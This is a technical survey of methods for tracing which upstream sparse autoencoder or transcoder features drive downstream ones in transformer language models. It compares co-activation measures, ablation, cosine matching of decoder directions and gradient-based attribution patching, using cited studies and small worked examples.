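# Tracing which upstream sparse features drive downstream ones: co-activation and gradient attribution

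## Sparse features, layers and what it means for one feature to drive another

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output, in steps a person can follow. Much of this work on language models now uses *features*. A feature is one element of a learned decomposition, which is a set of parts trained to stand in for the network's activations or weights. A feature's activation is zero or near zero on most inputs. Many features match something nameable, such as Polish surnames or the word "panic".

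The features active on a sentence describe the network's internal state. To explain a computation, a researcher also needs to know which features made a later one fire. The candidate cause, computed earlier, is the upstream feature. The feature to be explained is the downstream feature, and a scored link between the two is an edge. Researchers find edges mainly by counting how often features fire together over a large body of text, or by sending gradients (derivatives) backward from the downstream feature. Both methods are faster substitutes for deleting the upstream feature and running the network again.

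### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every layer so far.

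Each block of the network adds to the stream twice. If x is the vector at one token, then

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes how much weight to give each token up to the current one, and a separate linear map determines what the head copies from those tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. The simplest such nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Most models also rescale the vector before each layer, a step called normalisation. Since layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, layer 20 can read layer 2's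 output directly, unless something in between has cancelled it.

### From activations to features

Neurons are poor units to study because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's suspected explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This would work because few concepts are present at once.

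A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those combinations. It rewrites one layer's activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions:

pᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

fᵢ = ReLU(pᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The first two lines are the encoder. It subtracts an offset b from x, takes the dot product with a learned vector eᵢ and adds a bias cᵢ. The result is feature i's *preactivation* pᵢ, and applying the ReLU to it gives the activation fᵢ. The last line is the decoder, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the layer has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

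The difference between preactivation and activation makes it harder to trace causes. Features with preactivations of −0.1 and −5 both have an activation of zero, but a slight increase would activate the first. Other SAEs use other cut-offs. JumpReLU passes a preactivation only if it exceeds a threshold specific to that feature, while TopK keeps the k largest positive preactivations and zeroes the rest. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public TopK SAEs that keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Under TopK, a feature can drop out even though its own preactivation has not changed, because another feature's has risen.

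No SAE reconstructs its layer's activations perfectly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that their SAEs for Pythia-70M leave 1–15% of the variance unexplained. They keep the reconstruction error as an explicit term, so that features plus error add up to the true activations.

A *transcoder* has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train transcoders on the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, with a sparsity penalty. A transcoder's features therefore replace the MLP's computation, while an SAE's features describe the activations at one point. In the cross-layer transcoders of *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and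 colleagues, 2025), a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

Weights can also be decomposed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix of a four-layer language model into a sum of rank-one matrices, or parts, each of which responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. Training favours decompositions in which, on any given input, a few parts suffice and any combination of the others can be removed without spoiling the result. On average, 205 of the 9,972 parts in use across the model are needed at each token position. An "active" part can be one that responds strongly to the input or one that matters to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues track the two separately, because later parts can suppress the effect of a strong response.

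### The missing links

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so the training doesn't link a feature in layer 4 to any feature in layer 5. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, describe this as the lack of a "vertical" connection between features. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and with 24,576 features in each, there are around six billion candidate pairs of features in adjacent layers.

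Reading the links off the model's weights is also difficult, because an MLP lies between the features. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is typically a dense mixture of very many neurons, so following its influence through the MLP could mean following each of those neurons through its own nonlinearity.

Marks and colleagues traced a circuit of features that help Pythia-70M continue a numbered list. One of these features, in the attention output of layer 3, promoted the next item in a sequence, but it had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't show how the model computed it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) reran the same method to explain that feature's activation instead of the model's output. Mueller found a chain of layer-0 features for particular numbers, then layer-1 features for runs of numbers in any order, then layer-2 features for increasing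 runs. The search also turned up features for numbered citations, which may have had more to do with the texts in the sample than with counting.

### Three questions behind "drives"

A claim that one feature drives another may answer any of three questions, and the answers can disagree for the same pair.

We can tell whether two features fire together in a dataset by counting how often they do. But two features with a common cause will fire together even if neither influences the other.

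In one sense, an upstream feature drives a downstream one if a small change in the upstream feature would change the downstream feature's activation. The slope measures this effect for one input, at the activations the network actually has on it. It may not hold for a change as large as switching a feature off.

In one sense, an upstream feature drives a downstream one if removing the upstream feature would change the downstream one. This compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Mueller traces this notion of cause to David Hume and to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event depends on a cause if it occurs with the cause and would not have occurred without it.

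Removal makes the best common yardstick because it is an experiment on the network itself. For a single intervention, as Li notes, rerunning the model gives the exact answer. The *ablation effect* of an upstream feature u on a downstream feature d is

d − (d recomputed with u set to zero)

A positive value means that u was raising d's activation, and a negative value means that u was lowering it. Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. Balcells and colleagues average the difference and then take its absolute value, so a feature that excites d gets the same score as one that suppresses it by the same average amount.

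The experimenter runs the model up to the upstream layer, encodes the residual stream with that layer's SAE, sets one feature to zero and decodes. Balcells and colleagues then add back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that the SAE's imperfections do not count as an effect of the feature. Since the decoder is linear, these steps subtract uᵢdᵢ, the feature's activation times its direction, from the stream. The model then runs to the next layer, whose SAE gives the new downstream activations.

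Setting an ordinary neuron to zero is debatable, because the neuron may never be at zero in normal operation. Mueller considers zero a principled choice for SAE features because it is their default value. A more serious limitation is that an ablation's result applies only to the input it was run on. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a feature for Polish surnames that matters to a later feature on one sentence. That result doesn't establish whether English surnames would have the same effect on the later feature in another sentence, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without the later one.

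### Direct and total effects

When the two features lie several layers apart, removing the upstream one also changes features in the layers between them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines the total effect as the effect when changes can spread through the network by any path, and the direct effect as the effect when they can spread only along the direct path. The rest is the indirect effect. These concepts come from Judea Pearl's work on causality, and *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied them to language models to measure how much of a model's gender bias passes through particular neurons or attention heads.

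Suppose an upstream feature u affects a downstream feature d both directly and through an intermediate feature m, with m = u and d = ReLU(u + 2m). When u = 1, d is 3. If we set u to zero and let m respond, d falls to 0, so the total effect of u on d is 3. If we instead hold m at 1, d falls only to 2, so the direct effect is 1.

Real networks contain starker cases. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) set single neurons to their average value over 25,600 tokens of text and measured the change in the model's output, once with everything free to respond (the total effect) and once with the scale of the normalisation step held fixed (the direct effect). The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six neurons suspected of working through that scale, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small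 fraction of the total.

The intermediary there was a normalisation scale, but whether an effect is "direct" always depends on what one counts as an intermediary. For links between features, the intermediaries are the other features, and a direct effect passes through none of them. It can still span many layers, as Bushnaq and colleagues stress, because the residual stream carries it past the layers in between.

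Even when each step in a chain depends on the one before it, the last step may not depend on the first. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

### A small example

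A network of a few features is enough to tell these notions apart. Let u1 and u2 be upstream features that are 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise, and let three downstream features depend on them:

AND = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1)

OR = min(1, u1 + u2)

INHIBITION = ReLU(u1 − 2·u2)

AND fires only if both upstream features do. OR fires if at least one does, and its activation is no higher when both do. An SAE's own ReLU has no upper limit, so the model's layers in between must impose one. A single neuron can do this, since min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s). INHIBITION fires when u1 is active and u2 is inactive. Let b be a bystander that fires exactly when u1 does but has weight zero in all three formulas. There are no intermediate features, so direct and total effects are the same.

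On an input where u1 = u2 = 1, and therefore b = 1, the ablation effects are:

| Downstream feature | Activation | Remove u1 | Remove u2 | Remove u1 and u2 | Remove b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| INHIBITION | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For AND, ablating either upstream feature removes the full activation of 1. The two effects therefore sum to 2, so one cannot read ablation effects as shares of a total. For INHIBITION, ablating u2 raises the downstream feature from 0 to 1, which gives u2 an effect of −1. A researcher who examined only the features that fired on this input would never run that test, because the downstream feature did not fire.

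In the OR case, ablating one feature at a time misses both real causes. Removing u1 changes nothing because u2 suffices, and vice versa, so both get the same score as the bystander. Mueller gives the example of two children who hit a bottle with rocks at the same moment. Neither throw made the difference, yet it would be odd to say that neither broke the bottle. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that their own ablations have the same limitation.

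Removing features in pairs distinguishes u1 from b, because OR falls to 0 without u1 and u2 but stays at 1 without b and u2. However, the 205 parts that Bushnaq and colleagues' model needs at an average position already make 20,910 pairs. Mueller suggests also switching on inactive features, in addition to switching off active ones, which requires less computation than testing every pair. Starting from an input with nothing active, turning on u1 alone raises OR to 1, while turning on b alone leaves it at 0.

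It is uncertain how often real models contain a true OR. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Mueller added that when an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each cause has a measurable effect of its own.

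## Measuring which features fire together across layers

Looking for edges by counting joint firings takes little compute because it needs no interventions or gradients. Balcells and colleagues did this for all 11 pairs of adjacent layers in GPT-2 small, using SAEs applied to the residual stream at the start of each layer.

### From text to graph

Their procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Run a batch of text through the model (32 passages of 128 tokens) and encode the residual stream with each layer's SAE.
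2. For every upstream feature in one layer and every downstream feature in the next, update a few running totals, such as the number of tokens on which both fired.
3. Throw the activations away and repeat, up to 10 million tokens.
4. Convert the totals into a similarity score for each pair.
5. Set scores below 0.1 to zero, choose a higher threshold for display, and draw what is left as edges.

The method keeps running totals because the 12 SAEs produce about 3 trillion activation values over 10 million tokens, far too many to store. Even the finished scores, four for each of the six billion pairs, take up about 100 gigabytes.

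Counting also requires a rule for when a feature has fired. Maximum activation varies widely between features, so a single cut-off for all of them would count some as never active and others as active on most tokens. Balcells and colleagues instead count a feature as active on a token if it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum over a sample of 17.5 million tokens. However, an upstream feature at 15% of its maximum may still be enough to set off a downstream one, which would then be counted as firing without it. Each feature's cut-off also depends on a single token, the one where its activation was highest.

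### Four measures on the small example

Let N(u) be the number of tokens on which the upstream feature fires, N(d) the number on which the downstream feature fires, and N(u,d) the number on which both do. Three of the four measures use only these counts:

Sufficiency = N(u,d) / N(u)

Necessity = N(u,d) / N(d)

Jaccard similarity = N(u,d) / (N(u) + N(d) − N(u,d))

Sufficiency is the share of upstream firings that come with a downstream firing. Necessity is the share of downstream firings that come with an upstream firing. Jaccard similarity divides the tokens where both fire by the tokens where at least one does. The fourth measure, Pearson correlation, skips the 20% rule and uses the activations themselves:

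Pearson = (mean of u·d − mean of u × mean of d) / (standard deviation of u × standard deviation of d)

It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line predicts one activation from the other.

Suppose we run the small network from the previous section on 100 tokens. The features u1 and u2 each fire on 20 tokens, and both fire on 10. AND fires on 10 tokens, OR on 30, and INHIBITION on the 10 where u1 fires without u2. The bystander b fires on the same 20 tokens as u1. For u1 and AND, the mean product is 0.1, the means are 0.2 and 0.1, and the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, so the Pearson correlation is (0.1 − 0.02) / 0.12, or 0.67.

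| Upstream | Downstream | Both fire | Sufficiency | Necessity | Jaccard | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | AND | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| b | AND | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| u1 | OR | 20 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| u1 | INHIBITION | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| u2 | INHIBITION | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |

The bystander gets the same scores as the real cause. More text won't help unless it includes tokens where only one of b and u1 fires. The counts also don't give the direction of an edge. Swapping the two features turns sufficiency into necessity and leaves the other two measures unchanged, so the direction from u to d comes entirely from the order of the layers. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) accordingly keeps two graphs, one for concepts that occur together across a corpus and one, built with a transcoder, for earlier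 concepts that seem to support later ones.

Suppression is even harder to find. In the example, u2 switches INHIBITION off, and three of the measures are zero for this pair, just as they would be for two unrelated features that happen never to fire together. The Pearson correlation is negative, but it gets closer to zero as features get sparser. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens and never together, their correlation is only −0.01. A graph that discards everything below 0.1 will therefore contain essentially no inhibitory edges.

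Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature's state tells you about the other's. It is high when two features tend to fire together, but also when one tends to be off while the other is on. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) clusters features within one SAE using mutual information divided by the geometric mean of the two features' entropies. In the example, this normalized score is 0.46 for u1 and AND and 0.06 for u2 and INHIBITION. The suppressing pair's score is low but nonzero, and it has no sign to distinguish suppression from co-activation. A graph that keeps only the top 1% of pairs, as that paper's does, would probably omit this pair.

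### What the GPT-2 graph contains

The most common kind of strong edge joins a feature to what looks like a copy of itself. Balcells and colleagues call a feature *passed through* if some feature in the next layer correlates with it at 0.95 or more. One chain links a panic and fear feature in each of the first six layers, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every link. One would expect copies like these in the residual stream.

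To choose the 0.95 threshold, an experimenter looked at pairs of features with labels written by GPT-3.5 and judged whether the two meant the same thing. The threshold was moved up or down after each answer. Some of the labels were wrong. One feature labeled as being about padding and cushioning correlated at 0.99 with a next-layer feature labeled as being about flat objects, but on inspection the first just fired on the words "pad" and "pads". The graph can help catch labeling mistakes like this.

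By the same standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers. These figures depend heavily on the threshold, since a feature whose best match is 0.93 counts as one disappearance and one appearance. A vanished feature may also still be in the model if the next SAE failed to learn it. To check for this, Balcells and colleagues looked for the old feature's direction in the next layer's reconstruction error. They saw no sign of it, and suggest that the missing features may have split or merged.

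Some pairs of edges resemble logic gates. Candidate ANDs are downstream features with exactly two upstream neighbours whose necessity is at least 0.999. For example, one such feature fires on mentions of Estonia. One of its neighbours responds to places in the Baltic region, and the other to place names, especially Estonian ones. The same search using sufficiency gives candidate ORs, such as a feature for the word "Life" with one neighbour for organisations that have "Life" in their name and another for terms like "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

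The labels make these examples plausible, but the rule itself is weak. High necessity means that the downstream feature doesn't fire without both neighbours, but not that it fires whenever both do. In the small example, INHIBITION has exactly two upstream features with a necessity of 1.0, u1 and b, so the rule would label it "u1 AND b". The rule would also skip the real AND, which has three such neighbours (u1, u2 and b). Counting three features at a time would distinguish the two here, because AND fires on all 10 tokens where u1 and u2 fire together, while INHIBITION fires on only 10 of the 20 where u1 and b do. Pairwise totals don't contain that information, and collecting it for every triple would take far more computation.

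Community detection finds larger structure by grouping features that have many or strong edges among themselves. Many of the resulting communities are long chains of passed-through features. Others fan out. In one, a layer-2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a layer-4 feature responds only to evidence in court. A less tidy community covers both the names "Allen" and "Adams".

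Balcells and colleagues treat all of these results as correlations. In their ablation check, higher scores were only weakly associated with larger causal effects.

### Too few joint firings

Features are sparse, so two of them rarely fire together. For layers 4 and 5, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of pairs fired together 10 times or fewer over 2 million tokens. Over 10 million tokens, the share was still 86%.

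The great majority of those pairs are surely unrelated, so the figure isn't alarming in itself. But a low count can mean several things. Two features that each fire on one token in 10,000 will each fire about 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, and if they are unrelated, they should fire together 0.1 times on average. A count of zero is therefore the most likely result whether the features are unrelated or one suppresses the other. A feature that fires once in a million tokens fires only about 10 times in total, so even if it always fired with another feature, the pair would still be among those that "almost never" co-fire.

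High scores can also mislead when the upstream feature rarely fires. If it fires three times and the downstream feature fires each time, sufficiency is 1.0. To be 95% confident that the true value is at least 0.999, the cut-off for the logic gates, one would need about 3,000 upstream firings without a miss. In this dataset, only features that fire at least once per 3,300 tokens on average reach that number. Even this estimate assumes that firings are independent, which they usually aren't, because a rare word tends to turn up many times in the same document.

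The paper repeated the Pearson calculation with 100 million tokens and found that scores changed by 0.00019 on average, which it gives as the reason for staying with 10 million. But most pairs score close to zero in both runs, so the average provides very little information about the rare features.

### Changing what counts as together

By contrast, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built a separate graph for each prompt. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. From each layer they took the features that ranked among the five most active at any token of the prompt. They linked pairs of features in adjacent layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens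 in general text, and examined the connected groups that remained.

On a prompt about the capital of China, one group of features related to China and another to capital cities. The researchers could switch off the group for one country, turn up the group for another, and make the model give the second country's answer. This worked 96% of the time over questions about capitals, currencies and languages, compared with 83% when they used only the single most influential feature for each concept. It worked much less often for verbs. Swapping one verb for another succeeded 48% of the time, and swapping the task, such as from past tense to antonym, succeeded 23% of the time.

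Co-activation on one prompt can find groups of features that matter, but it is less clear what the edges inside a group mean. The country prompts have about thirty tokens. If two features fire only on the word "China", their correlation over the prompt is exactly 1, whatever the relation between them, so a group will tend to include any features active on the same word. Deng and colleagues also measured the effect of their interventions on the model's answer, not on neighbouring features, so they did not test the individual edges. Choosing which groups stood for which concept took some manual work.

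Both of these methods compare features at the same token, so they miss influence that attention carries between tokens. For example, a feature can fire on the word "capital", and an attention head can carry that information to a token several places later, where it activates a feature in the next layer. The two features never fire at the same token, so their count is zero. A wider window would catch such a pair. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counts two features as co-occurring if both fire anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. It does this within a single layer, to find broad groupings such as a cluster for code and mathematics. A window that wide would be a poor way to find edges, because it would link almost all features that share a topic.

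Another option is to count the tokens on which a part matters instead of those on which it fires. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for the parts of their decomposed weight matrices. A trained network estimates each part's importance to the output at each token, and two parts count as co-active when both estimates exceed 0.01. A clustering algorithm then uses these counts to merge parts, including parts from different layers, when merging shortens the overall description of what the model is using. The counts would exclude a part with no effect on the output, but would still include one that mattered on the same tokens for an unrelated reason. The method groups parts without showing which ones drive the others, and the team rarely used it because they found most parts interpretable on their own.

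### Matching directions instead of counting

It is also possible to link layers without running any text. Since the residual stream tends to carry directions forward, a feature that persists should have nearly the same decoder direction in the next layer's SAE. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (length of dᵢ × length of dⱼ)

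Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used a related measure to match features one to one between layers of Gemma 2. They chose the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between feature directions, after multiplying each direction by its feature's firing threshold to account for activations growing with depth. They then had a language model compare the written descriptions of the features in each pair. It rated almost no pairs as the same in the early layers, and more from about layer 10 onward.

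In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) drop the one-to-one requirement. For a feature in the residual stream after a given layer, they find the most similar direction in each of the stream before that layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the feature was carried over. If the only close match is in the MLP or attention output, that component probably created the feature. If the earlier stream and a component's output both contain close matches, the component probably modified an existing feature. Repeating the search layer by layer gives a *flow graph* that traces one feature through the model.

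The paper's main example traces a particle-physics feature in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B back to earlier layers. At layer 7, the traced feature has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 with its best match in the earlier residual stream. The paper suggests that the MLP added the theme of measurement to a vaguer theme of experiments.

To test whether these matches matter when the model runs, they sampled tokens from four datasets and checked which of each active feature's matched predecessors were also active. In Gemma, the largest group was features with no active matched predecessor, which they call "From nowhere" and attribute to sporadic firing or matching errors. For the other features, they removed the predecessor and checked whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked clearly better than removing one picked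 at random from the closest five, so similarity of direction carries some causal information. When a feature had several active predecessors, though, switching it off usually required removing all of them.

Balcells and colleagues had also tried cosine similarity between layers but dropped it after unpromising early results. The groups may disagree partly because they wanted different things. Cosine similarity is good at recognising the same feature one layer later. It is much less useful when the model computes a new feature from old ones, because an MLP can write its result in any direction. AND need not point the same way as u1 or u2, so cosine matching would probably find no parent for any of the three downstream features in the small example. Even a close match in the MLP output identifies only the component that wrote the feature, not the features the MLP read.

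However, the method doesn't depend on sampled activations. It can compare the direction of a feature that fires only once in a billion tokens, and a feature doesn't score higher just because it happens to fire alongside another. Both SAEs must describe the same space, though. Laptev and colleagues had to train new attention SAEs for Gemma because the public ones take vectors with 2,048 dimensions, while the residual stream has 2,304.

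The features that match best across layers may also be the ones that least need explaining. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the machine-written explanations of matched features in neighbouring layers. The average similarity was 0.682 for the strongest geometric matches and 0.157 for the weakest. But the strong matches were overwhelmingly features for a single token, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt", so it is fairly clear what makes them fire.

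Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, tried both approaches on Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2–3% of features had a match by direction in the adjacent layer, but 97.4–99.8% had at least one strong co-firing partner five or six layers away. A pair counted as strong if it fired together more than eight times as often as chance predicts.

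The first number suggests that Geneformer rebuilds its features at nearly every layer, in which case cosine matching would find few matches. The second is less impressive than it looks, because each feature had about 4,600 candidates and needed only one match. The measure also favors rare features. Two features that each fire on 0.06% of the 500,000 positions should fire together 0.18 times by chance, so two joint firings are enough to pass.

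In the companion paper *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) reports that 91–95% of the features that responded to ablations also had an incoming co-firing edge, and takes this as validation of both methods. But 89–95% of all features in those layers had one, so a random selection of features would have given about the same result.

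## Sending gradients backward from a downstream feature

Counting gives the bystander b the same scores as the real cause u1, because the counts contain no information about how the network computes the downstream feature. Derivatives depend on that computation. If the computation doesn't use b, a small change to b doesn't change the downstream activation, so the derivative is zero no matter how often the two features fire together.

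### From a slope to an estimated ablation effect

Take one input and treat the downstream activation d as a function of a single upstream activation u, with everything between them free to respond. Close to the current value of u, a straight line approximates this function:

d(u + Δ) ≈ d(u) + Δ · ∂d/∂u

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Switching the upstream feature off is a change of Δ = −u, so

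d(0) ≈ d(u) − u · ∂d/∂u

and therefore

d(u) − d(0) ≈ u · ∂d/∂u

The left side is the ablation effect, and the right side is *gradient times activation*, the slope multiplied by the distance from the current activation down to zero. The two are equal if d follows a straight line down to u = 0. If d curves gently, the error is roughly half the second derivative times u², so doubling the activation roughly quadruples the error.

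Researchers used this estimate to shrink image-recognition networks long before anyone applied it to sparse features. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) applied it to feature maps (the outputs of single filters) and removed those with little estimated effect on the training loss. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out the same calculation for a single activation but keeps only the absolute value, which doesn't show whether the activation raises or lowers the result.

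With an SAE feature, raising the activation by one unit adds the feature's decoder direction v to the residual stream x. The score is therefore

u × (v · ∇ₓd)

where ∇ₓd is the gradient of the downstream activation with respect to x. If the downstream feature is an active one in the next layer's SAE, this gradient is its encoder vector carried back through the block in between. Li writes the slopes for all pairs at once as a product of three matrices: the downstream encoder, the block's Jacobian (the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) and the upstream decoder.

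Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) applied the formula to the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The target was the difference between the model's logits (its raw scores for the next token) for "basketball" and "golf", which is an output rather than a feature. Among the layer-9 features active on "Jordan", one scored clearly higher than the others. It fires on text with words such as "layup" and "point guard".

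Some features for the ends of full names, such as "Judas Priest", also scored high for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth, but not for Serena Williams. This suggested that the model recognises Williams by her first name alone. The team tested this by changing a handful of athletes' surnames to Smith. The model kept its answer in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had scored low.

### The AND gate

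In the small example, AND = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1). When u1 = u2 = 1, the preactivation is 1, where the ReLU has a slope of 1. The bystander b is also active but does not appear in the formula.

| Upstream feature | Activation | Derivative of AND | Gradient times activation | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores match ablation for all three features, and b scores zero. Like the ablation effects, the scores sum to 2, while AND's activation is only 1. The difference comes from the bias of −1, which belongs to no upstream feature. For any active ReLU that reads features directly, the scores sum to the activation minus the bias. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its activation only if one lists the bias as a separate contribution.

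The score matches the effect of ablation here because removing u1 lowers the preactivation from 1 to exactly 0, the lowest it can go before the ReLU's slope changes. If u2 were 0.5 instead, u1 would still score 1, but removing it would lower AND by only 0.5, because AND can't go below zero.

Gradient times activation also assigns a score of 0 to features that are off. INHIBITION = ReLU(u1 − 2·u2) fires when u1 = 1 and u2 = 0. Its derivative with respect to u2 is −2, but the activation of u2 is 0, so u2's score is 0. A graph of these scores would show u1 as the only cause, whereas a graph of raw derivatives would also show u2, whose absence allowed INHIBITION to fire.

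### Comparing with another prompt

Zero is not the only possible comparison. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one activation from one run into the other, and measures what changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the copying with the same straight-line estimate:

change in d ≈ (u_patch − u) · ∂d/∂u

Here u_patch is the feature's activation on the other prompt. Setting u_patch to zero gives gradient times activation again, but with the sign reversed, because the formula now describes the change in d instead of the decrease in d.

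Nanda's example is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In the other prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Both prompts require the model to recognise that a name should come next, so the features that do this barely differ between the runs and get scores near zero. Patching therefore shows what distinguishes the two prompts, and it can miss features that both answers depend on. In the AND example, comparing u1 = u2 = 1 with an input where only u2 fires gives u1 a score of −1 and u2 a score of 0, although AND requires both.

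Nanda found the estimate reasonably accurate for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. It should therefore work better for single features, which are small pieces of the stream.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the method to the links between attention heads and MLPs. On one task in a small four-layer model, their estimates matched the results of actual patching fairly weakly (R² = 0.27), and the gradients seemed to overstate effects by about a factor of two. Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking links by gradient was better than a search that patched links directly at recovering the circuits earlier researchers had found by hand. The ranking can apparently be useful even when the estimated effect sizes are inaccurate, although the hand-found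 circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison.

The choice of target also matters. One common target is the distance between the model's current output and its original output. When nothing has been changed, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and the method gives no information. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific targets, such as the difference between two logits.

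The errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, which makes it practical to measure the worst cases exactly and keep the gradient estimates elsewhere. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching beat every other fast approximation they tested, but they also identified two ways it can miss important components.

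Nanda worries more about such misses than about false alarms, because a researcher can check the top-scoring candidates with real patching but will never look at a cause that scored near zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends using large scores to shortlist edges to check by patching or ablation.

### What the backward pass saves

Backpropagation starts at the downstream feature and works toward the input, multiplying by each layer's derivatives. At each layer, it computes the derivative of the downstream feature with respect to every activation in that layer. A single pass therefore gives the derivatives for all upstream features in all earlier layers and at all tokens, and computing each score then takes one more multiplication.

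Ablation requires a new forward pass for each upstream feature, because each run removes only one. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, patching each head at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speedup but admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, since one could patch large pieces first and subdivide only those that matter. Even GPT-2 small has around 10,000 edges between heads, MLPs and the residual stream, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

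These figures assume a single downstream target. One backward pass scores all upstream features for their effect on that target, while one ablation shows the effects of a single upstream feature on everything after it. Scoring every edge between two layers takes a backward pass for each downstream feature or an ablation for each upstream feature, so the backward pass's advantage shrinks.

Sparsity shrinks it further, because only active features need ablating. In the SAEs Li studied, only 16 features are active at each token. Li timed 48 interventions on one block of Pythia-70M, enough to try each of the 16 features at three strengths. Exact recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 10.3 for a derivative-based prediction that also reapplies the TopK rule. The prediction was faster than recomputation from 192 interventions upward on an Apple M4 laptop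 chip, but was still slower at 768 on the A100.

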